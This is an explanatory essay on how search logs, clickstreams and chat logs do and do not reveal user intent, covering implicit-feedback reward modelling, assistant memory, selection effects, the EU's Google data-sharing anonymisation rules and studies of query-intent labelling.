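# What clickstream and search logs reveal and conceal about user intent for AI assistants

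## What the logs record, and the argument that leads from behaviour to goals

A search log is a search engine's timestamped record of the queries people entered, the results it showed them, and the clicks that followed. A clickstream records, in time order, the pages a person visits and the things they click, on one site or across many. A chat log records a person's conversations with an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, along with any ratings they gave. Search engines use these records to rank pages and sell advertising. Companies that build AI assistants use them to train models and tailor answers to individual users.

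Using logs to study intent means inferring what a person wanted from what the person did. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia supported this inference in September 2025, when it decided what Google must do to remedy its monopoly in search. The court found that knowledge drawn from user data gives "a strong proxy for users' intent", in a passage that Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025) reproduces. The strength of the proxy depends on what the records contain and what "intent" means.

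### What each record contains

The court calls the core of a search log "user-side data". This includes the query and the response, the link the person clicked, how long they hovered over a link, and whether and how quickly they clicked back from the page. Google keeps such a log, called Glue. Another digest of the opinion by Search Engine Roundtable (2025) lists Glue's fields: the query's text and language, the user's location and device type, what appeared on the results page, and what the user clicked or hovered over. Papers from Google's appeal, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*, add the time of the search and every result and feature on the page, in order, for the preceding thirteen months. The order matters because a click means little without the list of what else the person could have clicked.

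Software inside the browser can make a much more detailed record. *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension for laboratory studies that logs typing, clicks, scrolling, tab switches and the text under the mouse pointer. In the paper's sample log, someone types "how solar panels work". Just under a second later, the extension logs a search event, with the name of the search engine and links to saved copies of the page and its ranking. Less than a second after that, it logs a mouse movement of about two pixels. Researchers can use events like these to compute dwell time, the recorded time between opening a page and leaving it. He, Xia and colleagues built the tool partly because people now read AI-written summaries on the results page and never open a website, so a log of queries, clicks and addresses misses what they read. None of the six earlier tools in their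 comparison could extract those summaries. SearchLog saves the text, which shows that the summary was on the page but not that anyone read it.

A chat log holds whole sentences from both the person and the assistant. Besides the conversation, OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists the internet address, browser, device, country and time zone, the date and time of each request, the features a person uses, the actions they take, and when they submit feedback on an answer. The log contains a person's reason for asking only if they volunteer it. People sometimes explain themselves to an assistant in a way they never would to a search box ("my father's hand has started shaking").

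None of these records has a field for why the person acted or what came of it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to collect data on outcomes in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate an assistant's answer immediately, and again when an email on a similar subject arrived. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant, who would have looked satisfied in the chat log, had repeated ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence until one of them explained that the policy had been repealed.

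The numerical evidence here is limited. Homework made up 69% of what the extension captured, and trust was the only one of five dimensions whose change was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.045). The case of the repealed policy doesn't depend on these numbers. A colleague supplied the correction, and chat logs have no field for recording that.

### One session, three people

A session is a series of actions by one person, which analysts usually treat as finished after a period of inactivity. The invented record below, from one evening session, illustrates the gap.

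| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 21:04:10 | Query: "hand tremor causes" |
| 21:04:16 | Click on the first result |
| 21:04:30 | Return to the results page, after 14 seconds |
| 21:04:41 | Second query, picked from the suggestion list: "hand tremor parkinson's" |
| 21:04:42 | Results page with an AI summary at the top; no click |
| 21:06:00 | Video site; autoplay runs one video after another for forty minutes |

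The search engine's own log would stop before the videos. A clickstream that followed the person across sites would have all of it.

A patient could have produced this record. His hand has been shaking for a month and he wants to know whether to see a doctor. He left the first page because a cookie notice covered it. He then saw Parkinson's disease in the suggestion list, the summary frightened him, and he let videos play to avoid thinking about it.

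A patient's daughter could also have produced this log. Her father had an appointment the next morning, and she wanted to know what to ask. She found the list of causes she needed in fourteen seconds on the first page. She then glanced at the second results page and left the room to phone her father, so nobody was watching when the videos played.

Or the user was a novelist who needed a plausible illness for a character. She found the first page too clinical, but the summary told her everything she needed, so she stopped work and enjoyed forty minutes of videos. Every entry in the table is the same for all three people, down to the second.

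### Four things called intent

People who work with logs use "intent" for at least four different things. The first is the wording of the query, such as "hand tremor causes". The second is query intent, which is what a person wants from that particular query. The three people want roughly the same thing here, a list of causes. The third is the goal, which is the purpose in the person's life that the query serves. One person is deciding whether to see a doctor, another is preparing for an appointment and the third is finishing a chapter. The fourth is a considered preference, which is what the person would want after reflection and may differ from what they did. A week later, the patient might wish he had booked an appointment and gone to bed.

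An argument can easily start with evidence about wording and end with a claim about the goal. *ITO* (Hu, Sumpter and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser that sorts open tabs by the user's intent without asking what it is. The paper defines intents as browsing goals, which can be "long-term aims or moment-to-moment motivations", so one word covers both query intent and goal. The software uses page titles and addresses, the path that led to each page, and timing. Quick switching between two pages may suggest that the user is comparing them, and a return after a long idle spell may suggest that the user has resumed something. The software then labels the group of tabs with a name such as "Headphone Shopping".

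The label for the tremor session might be "Hand Tremor Research", which would be correct for the patient, the daughter and the novelist. That is good enough for tidying tabs, and a user can rename the group or drag a page out of it, but it would be a poor basis for advice.

### How the records reach an assistant

Before anyone can train a model on user records, someone has to decide what counts as approval. Explicit feedback is a rating the person chose to give, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is behaviour that an analyst or a program interprets as a judgement, such as a click, time spent, or a reworded question. Most logs contain far more implicit feedback than explicit, and it is harder to interpret.

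*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* puts the difficulty in symbols. For a prompt and its answer, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the user's true preference $Y^*$, which nobody observes, from $T$, which is 1 if the user gives feedback and 0 if not, and from the observed signal $Y$, such as copying the answer. A copy is the joint outcome of liking and acting. In terms of probability,

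$$P(Y=1) = P(Y^*=1)\times P(T=1 \mid Y^*=1).$$

Suppose 80% of readers like a recipe and 10% of those copy it, while 50% like a piece of code and 60% of those copy it because they have to paste it somewhere to use it. Then 8% of readers copy the recipe and 30% copy the code, so a system that counts copies will rank the code far higher even though fewer people like it.

Records of behaviour reach assistants by four main routes.

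**The search component.** Many assistants ground their answers in web pages they look up. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described how Google's search index depends on user behaviour. Google counts, for instance, how often people clicked a page for a particular query. Quality and popularity signals that draw on user data help determine how often Google revisits a page to update its copy. Search Engine Roundtable notes that Google also trains a ranking model, RankEmbed, on 70 days of search logs and on scores from paid human raters. Clicks therefore influence an assistant that grounds its answers in such an index, even if its language model was never trained on click data.

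**Reward signals.** In training, a reward is a score used to make a model more likely to give some answers and less likely to give others. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless users opt out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), this data helps the company "better understand user needs and preferences". The policy does not describe the training method, but recent papers describe several.

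*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on assistants that write software, treats each user reply as a verdict on the assistant's previous turn. Restating a requirement in different words counts as a rejection. A second model reads the conversation and labels each verdict positive or negative. It separately labels whether the user was fair, because a user may reject an answer that followed the instructions correctly.

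*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) does without a separate judge. In its example a user asks for YES or NO only, on whether water is wet. The assistant replies with a full sentence, and the user complains. The method takes each token (a word or piece of a word) $y_i$ of the old answer and asks how likely the model finds it with the complaint $o$ in view, compared with how likely it was without:

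$$\log\frac{p(y_i \text{ with } o)}{p(y_i \text{ without } o)}.$$

The model itself computes both probabilities, and in both cases its input also includes the original request and the answer up to that point. The words after "YES" should become less likely when the complaint is added to the input. The logarithm is then negative, and training lowers the probability of those words.

Both methods need a follow-up message. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on a chat system in public use, describes signals closer to a click. The system's developers trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. They used the predictions to help rank candidate answers, but judged them too biased to optimise directly. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also reports mixed results from training on the implicit feedback in two public collections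 of chat logs.

**Imitation of recorded actions.** A developer can also train a model to copy people's actions step by step, without scoring them. In April 2026 Meta told its staff that it would record how they used their computers. "Our models need real examples of how people actually use them," a spokesperson wrote to Fortune (2026). The fuller statement in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* mentions mouse movements, button clicks and dropdown menus. Meta paused the programme in June after it exposed sensitive data to the whole company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). Such recordings seem to be among the best ways to teach a model where a menu is, but they also include every detour the person made, without marking it as one.

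**Memory of one user's history.** This record stays linked to the individual user. ChatGPT used to save a memory mainly when a user gave a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember something. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out the system described in *Dreaming*, which works in the background and builds a picture of the user from many past chats. It is meant to carry forward what OpenAI calls "implicit preferences". In OpenAI's example, a user who mentions living near San Francisco should get local suggestions.

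OpenAI's Atlas browser went further. With the user's permission, it summarised the pages they visited and turned the summaries into "browser memories". OpenAI withdrew Atlas after ten months, as Hale (2026) reported in July in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*. One sample memory in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* describes a user as "interested in and planning and researching Big Sur travel", based on visits to a chamber of commerce site, some blogs, a hiking site and resort websites. The memory turns a list of addresses into a statement about someone's plans, but people also read resort websites to daydream. Unless a filter for private medical data caught it, a memory of the tremor session in the same style might read "The user is worried about having Parkinson's disease", which would be true of one of the three people.

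### The argument in seven premises

The argument from behaviour to goals starts with a record of what a person did. Its conclusion is that the person wanted what the behaviour seems to aim at, and that an assistant therefore serves them by supplying more of it. The argument needs seven premises to reach that conclusion.

1. The log holds the person's own need, and enough of it. For the daughter the need is partly her father's, and none of the logs would include what his doctor has already told them.
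2. The words identify the need. "Hand tremor causes" would have to point to one of the three people, or at least make one much likelier than the others.
3. A click picks the best of what the person saw. The first result would have to be the one that looked most useful, and not just the one at the top.
4. Leaving, and time spent, show how well the page met the need. Fourteen seconds was a failure for the patient and a success for the daughter.
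5. The goal existed before the act. If the patient had never thought of Parkinson's until the suggestion list offered the word, the second query doesn't reveal a question he arrived with.
6. The platform did not produce the behaviour. Autoplay chose each video after the first, and a site without autoplay might have recorded four minutes instead of forty.
7. The person would endorse what they did. The novelist probably would, and the patient might not.

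The first four premises lead from the record to query intent and a judgement of the results. Premises 5 and 6 are needed to interpret the behaviour as the pursuit of a goal the person already had. Premise 7 adds that an assistant ought to promote that goal. Small doubts about each premise add up. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all seven were true would be slightly less than half.

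Some uses of a log don't need the whole chain. A search engine that compares two pages over a million searches can tolerate a lot of random error, because one person's cookie notice offsets another person's quick success. Errors that skew everyone's data in the same direction don't cancel, however large the log grows. Averaging also doesn't help with an assistant's memory of a single user. If the assistant records the novelist as a worried patient, the mistake stays until she finds the entry in her memory summary and changes it.

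## Whose needs are in the log, and whose are missing

Premise 1 is that the log records the person's own need, and records enough of it. The main threat to this premise is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when some people, needs or actions are more likely than others to enter the data.

Suppose that mending a phone and living with a long illness are equally common needs in some town. Of the people with a broken phone, 90% use the internet, 80% of those type a question about it, and 75% of those use the search engine whose log an analyst is studying. That puts 54% of them in the log. For the people with a long illness the figures are 60%, 30% and 50%, which puts 9% of them in the log. The analyst will find six people asking about phones for every one asking about illness, and a log a thousand times larger will have the same ratio. For any two needs A and B,

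$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{logged})}{P(B \mid \text{logged})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(\text{logged} \mid A)}{P(\text{logged} \mid B)}.$$

The analyst needs the last fraction to correct the ratio but can't calculate it from the log alone, because people who never searched left no rows to count.

Selection effects determine which entries exist in the log, and they are easy to confuse with two other distortions that change what an entry means. The first is position bias, the tendency of higher-placed results to get more clicks whatever their quality, which affects people who searched but never looked further down the page. The second is platform-shaped behaviour, which is caused by the design of the service, like the forty minutes of autoplay in the tremor session. If the patient's neighbour has the same tremor and asks a pharmacist about it instead of searching, he will be missing from the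 search log, however carefully its entries are interpreted.

### Who uses the service and agrees to the recording

People who don't use a service are missing from its log, and they differ from the people who do. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2012) found that people with disabilities and people with chronic health conditions were disproportionately offline. Some people had only intermittent access, at a library or a friend's house. Many more people are online now, so the finding is mostly of historical interest, but it shows that the people missing from a search log can include some of those with the most medical questions.

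The training data is also missing people who have opted out of training, even if they use ChatGPT every day. People with something sensitive to discuss probably opt out more often than people who want a packing list.

Researchers outside the large AI companies often rely on two public collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with about a million conversations. (Liu, Zhang and Choi tried to learn from user feedback in both.) The WildChat team offered free use of the models behind ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their conversations recorded and published. The chatbot ran on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models, and visitors didn't need an account. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a research group's demonstration site, which included Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models.

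Both methods favour people who already follow AI closely, and both papers acknowledge that programmers, researchers and hobbyists are over-represented. Free access also attracts people who can't or won't pay for a better model, and anonymity attracts people who want to write things they wouldn't attach to an account. A retired person who uses an assistant on a phone to plan dinner had little reason to look for either site.

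The setting also affects which needs appear. A visitor to a site for comparing models may type a riddle to see which model gets it wrong. The conversation looks like a request for an answer, but the visitor already knows it. A developer who trained an assistant on these logs and treated every prompt as a need would overestimate how many people want help with riddles.

### Needs that nobody types

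Many needs never become a query. Someone might ask a pharmacist instead, be too ashamed to put the question in writing, or assume that a shaking hand is ordinary ageing and not realise there is anything to ask.

People may search for a subject rarely because they already understand it or because they don't know it exists, and the two cases look identical in a search log. Suppose a search engine receives very few queries about how to claim a certain disability benefit. The benefits office may explain the process so well that claimants have no questions, or most of the people entitled to the benefit may never have heard of it. In the first case an assistant can safely ignore the subject, while in the second it would do a lot of good by raising it unprompted. An analyst could tell the cases apart by comparing the number of claimants with the number of people entitled, but neither number comes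 from a search log.

Different kinds of log also miss different needs. Someone might ask a search engine for a pharmacy's opening hours and, in the same week, ask an assistant how to tell their sister about a diagnosis. Each log would be accurate but would include only some of that person's needs. Combining the logs would help, as would asking people to keep a diary of what they wanted to know, including the questions they gave up on.

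### Steps that happen on another site

Even when someone types out a need in full, they may do it on a different site from the one whose log the analyst has. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) tracked people from AI assistants to online stores, using a consumer panel in two English-speaking markets. Panel members had agreed to let the operator record the web pages they visited and their conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. For each person and each of twenty large online retailers, the study took the first answer that named the retailer and looked at the person's visits there over the next 24 hours. The main analysis includes only people who hadn't visited the store in the previous week and answers in which the assistant named the store before the person did.

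Some of those answers recommended a specific product. On 44% of the days when a shopper then opened a product page at the named store, at least one page showed a product from the answer the shopper had received. Popular products might produce some matches by chance, so Iannelli and Ai repeated the test with someone else's answer from the same month and country, which named the same store and responded to a similar request about the same product category. The match rate fell to 1.5%. In a separate period from February to June 2026, the two rates were 42% and 1.2%.

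The 44% is easy to misread because it leaves out everyone who didn't open a product page at the store. Of all the answers that named a specific product, about 2 in 100 led to a visit to that product's page within a day. The same people's rate in earlier weeks was 0.02 in 100. So the answer seems to have a large effect on which product people look at, even though most recommendations lead to no visit.

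Most of this is missing from the stores' own records. After the assistant recommended a product or a store, 89% of visits carried no sign of the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search, about the same share as for the shoppers' usual visits. When shoppers searched in the half-hour before the first visit, they named the recommended product 28% of the time, compared with 1% in earlier weeks.

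Iannelli and Ai illustrate the journey with an invented shopper who wants a lightweight running watch with GPS that lasts 30 hours or more. An assistant names the Contrail Run 5. The shopper types "contrail run 5" into a search engine and clicks through to a store. The search log contains three words from somebody who appears to know exactly what they want, and the store's log contains an ordinary visitor from search. Only the chat log shows that the shopper needed a light watch with a long battery life. If the Contrail Run 5 were discontinued, an assistant with the chat log could suggest a good replacement, but one with only the search log might suggest the Contrail Run 6, which could be heavier.

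A retailer that tried to fix this by studying only the visitors who arrive through an assistant's link would introduce another selection effect. When people first reached a store after an answer, 27% of those who hadn't visited it in the past week came through the link, compared with 12% of those who had. The visitors the retailer can identify are therefore disproportionately people who hadn't visited recently.

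The study is observational, so some shoppers may have had the product in mind before they asked. Iannelli and Ai checked for this. Shoppers had viewed the named products in the previous week no more often than products they visited on ordinary days (14% against 19%), and only 8% of the matched products had come up in the shopper's own earlier messages. A language model judged whether a page matched an answer, and a human reader who hadn't seen its verdicts confirmed 93% of a sample of its matches. The human agreed only 75% of the time with a second judge, which sorted answers into recommendations and mere mentions. The data covers visits, not purchases.

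Both authors work for Scrunch AI, which sells companies software for monitoring and improving how AI assistants present their brands. A finding that assistants send shoppers to stores unseen is good for that business. The paper also withholds the sizes of the panel and every subgroup as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check how many people the 44% is based on. The gap between 44% and 1.5% is large enough, and similar enough in both periods, that the basic finding is probably right. It's less clear that the exact percentages apply to shoppers who would never let a company record their chats.

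### Searching for somebody else

In August 2006 AOL, then a large American internet company, published three months of search queries for researchers, about twenty million queries from more than 650,000 users. AOL had replaced the user names with numbers, but every query from one person still carried the same number. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that the queries contained Social Security numbers and medical conditions, and that AOL's chief technology officer had left and two other workers had lost their jobs. AOL took the file down within days, but people had already copied it.

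The New York Times traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. The trade publication PPC Land lists the kind of queries that together identified her: numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper, a surname and a named housing development. Arnold told the Times that she often looked up medical conditions for her friends, to calm their worries. A reader who saw "hand tremors" in her history could easily have concluded that she was ill herself.

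The reporters had three months of Arnold's searches, far more than the few minutes in the tremor session. That was enough to find her name and town, but they had to ask her to learn whose hands were trembling. More data about a person makes it easier to work out who was typing, but it can remain just as unclear whether they were searching for themselves or for someone else.

One case can't show how common this is. Searches made for others partly correct for the absence of offline people from the log, but they attach those people's needs to the wrong person. A father who has never used a search engine can appear in the log through his daughter's searches about his tremor. This is useful for counting how many people ask about tremor, but an assistant that remembers the tremor as the daughter's might wrongly suggest that she avoid coffee.

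### Searches by software

An AI agent carries out a task by doing the searching and clicking itself. Suppose the daughter tells one to find a neurologist near her father with an appointment available this month. The agent might run thirty queries in a minute and open every clinic's page for less than a second. All of this activity comes from one need, but the software chose the wording, clicks and timing. An analyst who took it for human behaviour could mistake a calm user for a panicking one who disliked everything they found.

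Companies already filter out some automated traffic. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share search data with its rivals after removing "invalid traffic". According to PPC Land, invalid traffic means queries, views and clicks that don't come from people or don't reflect genuine interest, such as machine-generated activity. The dataset Google had previously offered still contained clicks that its own click-spam systems would have flagged.

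The daughter's agent fits this definition badly, because a machine generated the traffic but a person's genuine interest lay behind it. Her need disappears from the data if Google removes the thirty queries, and is counted thirty times if Google keeps them. A better record would link the queries to her original instruction, but that instruction is in the agent's chat log, which may belong to another company. Iannelli and Ai expect the same difficulty in shopping, since a person whose agent does the buying may never open the store's website.

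### How a minimum-count rule removes rare needs

A search log can lose more evidence of people's needs when its owner prepares it for someone else. The best-documented example is the European Commission's decision of 16 July 2026, which specifies how Google must share search data under Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Google must give rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data after anonymising the people who searched. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, AI chatbots that can search the web also qualify for the data. They may use it to improve how they find and rank web pages, but not to train general-purpose models. The data would therefore influence which pages a chatbot consults, but would not directly train its language model.

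Google had been offering an anonymised dataset since March 2024. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. Google also withheld the figures for a search result unless at least five signed-in users had seen it in the same country on the same type of device that quarter. If fewer than five had, Google merged device types and then countries to reach five.

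The first rule's effect is clearest in a small invented example. A thousand signed-in users search once each about a trembling hand.

| What the person wants | People | Different wordings | People per wording | Wordings that pass the 30-user rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of causes | 600 | 2 | 300 | 2 |
| To know whether a new medicine is to blame | 400 | 200 | 2 | 0 |

The rule removes 200 of the 202 wordings but only 400 of the 1,000 searches. Forty percent of the searchers wonder whether their medicine is causing the tremor, but anyone who received the remaining data would conclude that nobody does. Their question is lost because they phrase it in many ways ("shaky hands since new inhaler"), and the rule counts each wording separately. A need shared by fewer than thirty people in the world can't pass at all, even if they all use the same words.

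The real losses look similar. Francis and Dewes (2026), in *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data*, estimate that Google's method removed more than 99% of distinct queries and 42% of all searches. Google's own figures, which the Commission published only as ranges, are 90–100% of distinct queries and 30–40% of searches, according to PPC Land. The loss of distinct queries is so high because 80–90% of those Google receives over 13 months come from only one user each. Only one company took a licence for the data, and it acquired only a small sample.

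Dewes has an interest in the outcome because he works for DuckDuckGo, a search engine that would benefit from better data, but the argument he makes with Francis doesn't depend on that. They point out that a rare query need not identify anyone. Perhaps only one person has ever typed a particular question about whether two cereal makers use genetically modified ingredients, but it could have come from any of millions of people.

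The Commission's method checks words instead of whole queries. Software first picks out names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, then splits the rest of the query into single words. Each item must have appeared in the queries of more than 50 signed-in users over 13 months, so "shaky hands since new inhaler" passes even if only one person ever typed it. The rule is meant to catch secrets, such as a password that somebody pastes in to ask whether hackers have it, an example from *Anonymizing search click-and-query data while maintaining utility* (Jerome, Francis and Dewes, 2026). By the Commission's figures, the rule removes 10–20% of distinct queries.

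That is a great improvement for anyone studying rare needs, but the remaining losses still aren't random. A query that names a very rare disease may fail the word test, and so may one with an unusual misspelling. Google must also drop queries above a length limit, which it sets for each language so that 95% of distinct queries fall below it. In English the limit is between 50 and 75 characters, according to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*. "Why have my father's hands started shaking since he changed his blood pressure tablets" contains only common words, but Google would have to drop it because it has 86 characters. The data would then lose the words "my father's", which show that the question is about someone other than the user.

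Speakers of minority languages may be missing from the data more often than others. Google keeps the region in a search record only if at least 1,000 signed-in users share the searcher's region, language and type of device that day. Otherwise it replaces the region with the whole country, and if the group is still too small, it deletes the record. A Maltese speaker using a tablet in Latvia would probably be missing whatever she asked. Searches made with a photograph appear only as a placeholder. From AI Mode, Google's conversational search, rivals receive the first query of each session but not the follow-up questions, where people often explain what they meant.

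The method also breaks up search histories so that nobody can be identified from them, as Thelma Arnold was. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer whom the Commission paid for advice, explains the reasoning in his blog post *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*. Removing user identifiers turns the log into a "haystack" of separate queries. Google then relinks up to three queries if the person clicked a suggestion or typed a new query that contains the previous one. The two queries in the tremor session would stay together because the second came from the suggestion list. If the daughter next typed "questions for first neurologist appointment", Google would share that query separately, although it would help distinguish her from the novelist. Desfontaines acknowledges that recipients who want to understand queries in depth lose a lot without full sessions.

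Schwartz's *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (2026) quotes Google's objection that the order would make it "share people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". Google also argues that users haven't consented to the sharing, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Google tested a draft of the Commission's method on a week of Irish searches and says it re-identified several people in under two hours. TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying* reports that even Brave, a rival search engine, said the draft didn't protect users.

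The Commission replied that Google had picked out worst cases. It noted that the testing took at least two months and 10 to 15 engineers, who faced none of the contractual restrictions that recipients would. It also said Google hadn't shown that an attacker could find a chosen person, identify people from randomly selected records, or identify large numbers of people by simple means. This is a good answer to the claim that the data would expose everyone, but it is less reassuring for the few people a determined attacker could find. The Commission accepts that the technical measures leave some risk and relies on contracts and yearly audits to reduce it. Because of Google's tests, the final method uses larger regions and a minimum group of 1,000 users, up from 50.

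In May 2026 Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. In an example from the decision, "bus from dundrum to red cow" becomes "dundrum to red cow", which the method scores as 0.97 similar. The replacement protects the person who typed the query, but hides that they wanted a bus. The Commission calculated that fewer than 10% of distinct queries would keep their original wording over 13 months.

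On 29 September 2026 Google challenged the order at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg and asked the court to suspend it in the meantime, as The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports. The case appears to be still pending in early December. Google set 16 November as the date from which applicants could request samples, and rivals could receive the full data in early 2027 if the court doesn't intervene. Google keeps the original log either way, so its search engine and assistant can keep learning from rare queries that no rival will see.

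## What the words of a query say about the need behind it

Even when a log records the person's own need, an analyst has to infer it from very little text. *Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent* (Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues, 2012) reports that 70% of 12 million queries in a 2006 log from Microsoft's search engine consisted of one or two words. Premise 2 is that these words identify the need, or at least make one need much more likely than the others. Most research on this concerns query intent rather than the goal behind it.

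### Three kinds of query

Much of that research uses the scheme in *A taxonomy of web search* (Broder, 2002), which sorts queries by what the person is trying to do. People make navigational queries to reach a particular website, as when a traveller types "greyhound bus" to get to the bus company's home page. They make informational queries, such as "normocytic anemia", to find something to read, and transactional queries to find a site where they can do something further, such as buy a product or download a song. The difference matters for search engines because a navigational query usually has one right result, while a person with an informational query may want several.

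Broder estimated how common each kind was at AltaVista, then a major search engine, using a pop-up survey shown to randomly chosen users from June to November 2001. About 10% responded, which produced 3,190 usable answers, and 24.5% of these people had a specific site in mind. Broder couldn't find a simple question to separate informational from transactional queries, so he read 200 queries alongside the searchers' own descriptions of what they were looking for and estimated that 36% of queries were transactional. That left about 39% as informational.

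For the second estimate, he drew 1,000 queries at random from AltaVista's log, removed those that were sexual or not in English, and read the first 400 of the rest. He classified 20% as navigational, 48% as informational and 30% as transactional.

Broder acknowledged weaknesses in both methods, the pop-up survey and the reading of the query log. Sexual queries made up about 12% of the log but under 1% of the survey, so the people who answered the survey weren't typical. Reading the log avoids that problem but requires inferring intent from the query, which he called "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess". He warned that even his examples of the three classes might have other explanations.

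### Why the estimates differ so much

Jansen, Booth and Spink (2008), in *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries*, used the same three classes and got a very different result. Their program sorted about 1.5 million queries that some 535,000 users had typed into the search engine Dogpile on one day in May 2005, and it classed more than 80% of them as informational.

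| Estimate | Navigational | Informational | Transactional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broder, survey | 24.5% | about 39% | about 36% |
| Broder, 400 queries read by hand | 20% | 48% | 30% |
| Jansen and colleagues, program | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| Jansen and colleagues, corrected for the program's errors | about 15% | about 65% | about 20% |

Much of the gap comes from how the program worked. It first looked for signs of a navigational query, such as a company's name, part of a web address, or a length of only one or two words. It then looked for signs of a transactional query, such as the words "lyrics", "download" or "buy". A query counted as informational if it had informational signs, such as question words, or if it matched none of the signs. The program would therefore probably class a search for a company's website as informational if it didn't recognise the company's name.

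Broder also treated informational queries as the remainder, but his was smaller because a person reading a query can recognise far more websites and services than a word list can match. The size of the remainder also depends on which questions the researcher asks first. Jansen and colleagues cite Broder's survey as finding about 73% of queries informational, though his own estimate was 39%. The higher figure appears to cover everyone who had no particular site in mind, including those who wanted to shop or download something.

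Sample size can't explain much of the 33-point difference from Broder's log, although Jansen and colleagues suggest that earlier samples were too small. A random sample of 400 has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Jansen and colleagues also suggest that navigational queries are concentrated among the most popular ones, and all of the fifteen most frequent queries in a 2002 AltaVista log looked navigational. Merging repeated queries may have contributed more to the difference than sample size did. The Dogpile analysis counted a query once per user, so five searches for "hotmail" by the same person that day counted as one. The two studies also used different search engines, four years apart.

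To check the program, three people independently labelled 400 of the Dogpile queries and then agreed on a single label for each. The program matched their label 74% of the time. Of its 103 errors, 85 were navigational or transactional queries that it had called informational. If the program made errors at the same rate throughout the log, the true informational share would be about 65%, which would remove nearly half of the difference from Broder's log sample.

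Some queries had no obviously correct label. The three people classed "oreo" as navigational, assuming that the searcher wanted the biscuit's website, but Jansen and colleagues accept that the searcher might have wanted to read about the biscuit. They estimate that about a quarter of queries are unclear in this way and recommend giving them probabilities instead of a single class.

### Who can label a query

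The 74% measures how often a program's output matched the judgments of three people who hadn't typed the queries. It would be more useful to know how often outsiders' judgments match the searcher's own.

Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach (2012), in *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries*, asked both outside labelers and searchers about the same queries. They paid online workers to label 49,919 queries from T-Online, a large German web portal, and two workers labeled each query. Then, for just over a week, T-Online invited people who typed one of those queries to answer a survey about it, and 549 did. The labels were Broder's three classes plus "commercial" and "local", and a query could have several.

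The two groups gave exactly the same labels to only 11% of the queries. They agreed more often on single labels, matching 85% of the time on "local", 62% on "transactional", 60% on "commercial" and 45% on "navigational". The figure for "local" probably makes the agreement look stronger than it is, because searchers applied that label to only 7% of their queries, and two people who almost always answer "no" will usually agree.

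The low figure for "navigational" is odd, because a web address should be easy to recognise. The workers labelled at least 68% of the 549 queries navigational, but the searchers labelled only 35% that way. Lewandowski and colleagues found that many searchers had given implausible answers. Some had typed an address such as "facebook.com" and then denied having a specific site in mind. More than half of the survey answers failed checks of this kind. Among the 260 that passed, the navigational shares were much closer, at 56% for searchers and 63% for workers. The closer match is partly a result of the checks themselves, which removed answers that contradicted the obvious reading of the query.

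The searchers also called 78% of their queries transactional, far more than the workers did, but they may not have been wrong. One survey option, looking for a website to communicate with other people (such as Facebook), counted as transactional. Someone who typed "facebook.com" to talk to friends could truthfully have chosen that option, but the worker saw only the address.

Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues, in *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments* (2013), studied a smaller group that had more time to think. Eleven academics and doctoral students installed a browser add-on that saved their Google queries. They periodically labelled their queries from the previous 48 hours, leaving out any they wanted to keep private, and labelled 605 in total. Four of the researchers then labelled the same queries without knowing the searchers' labels, with at least two researchers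 per query.

The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance. If two people agree on a proportion $p_o$ of the queries and chance alone would produce $p_e$, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Verberne and colleagues treat 0.4 as moderate agreement.

| What the labeller judged | Two outsiders | Outsider and searcher |
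|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Whether the place matters | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Form wanted (text, image, video, map) | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Whether the time matters | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Whether the source must be trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Broder's three classes | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| How specific an answer the person wants | 0.26 | 0.05 |

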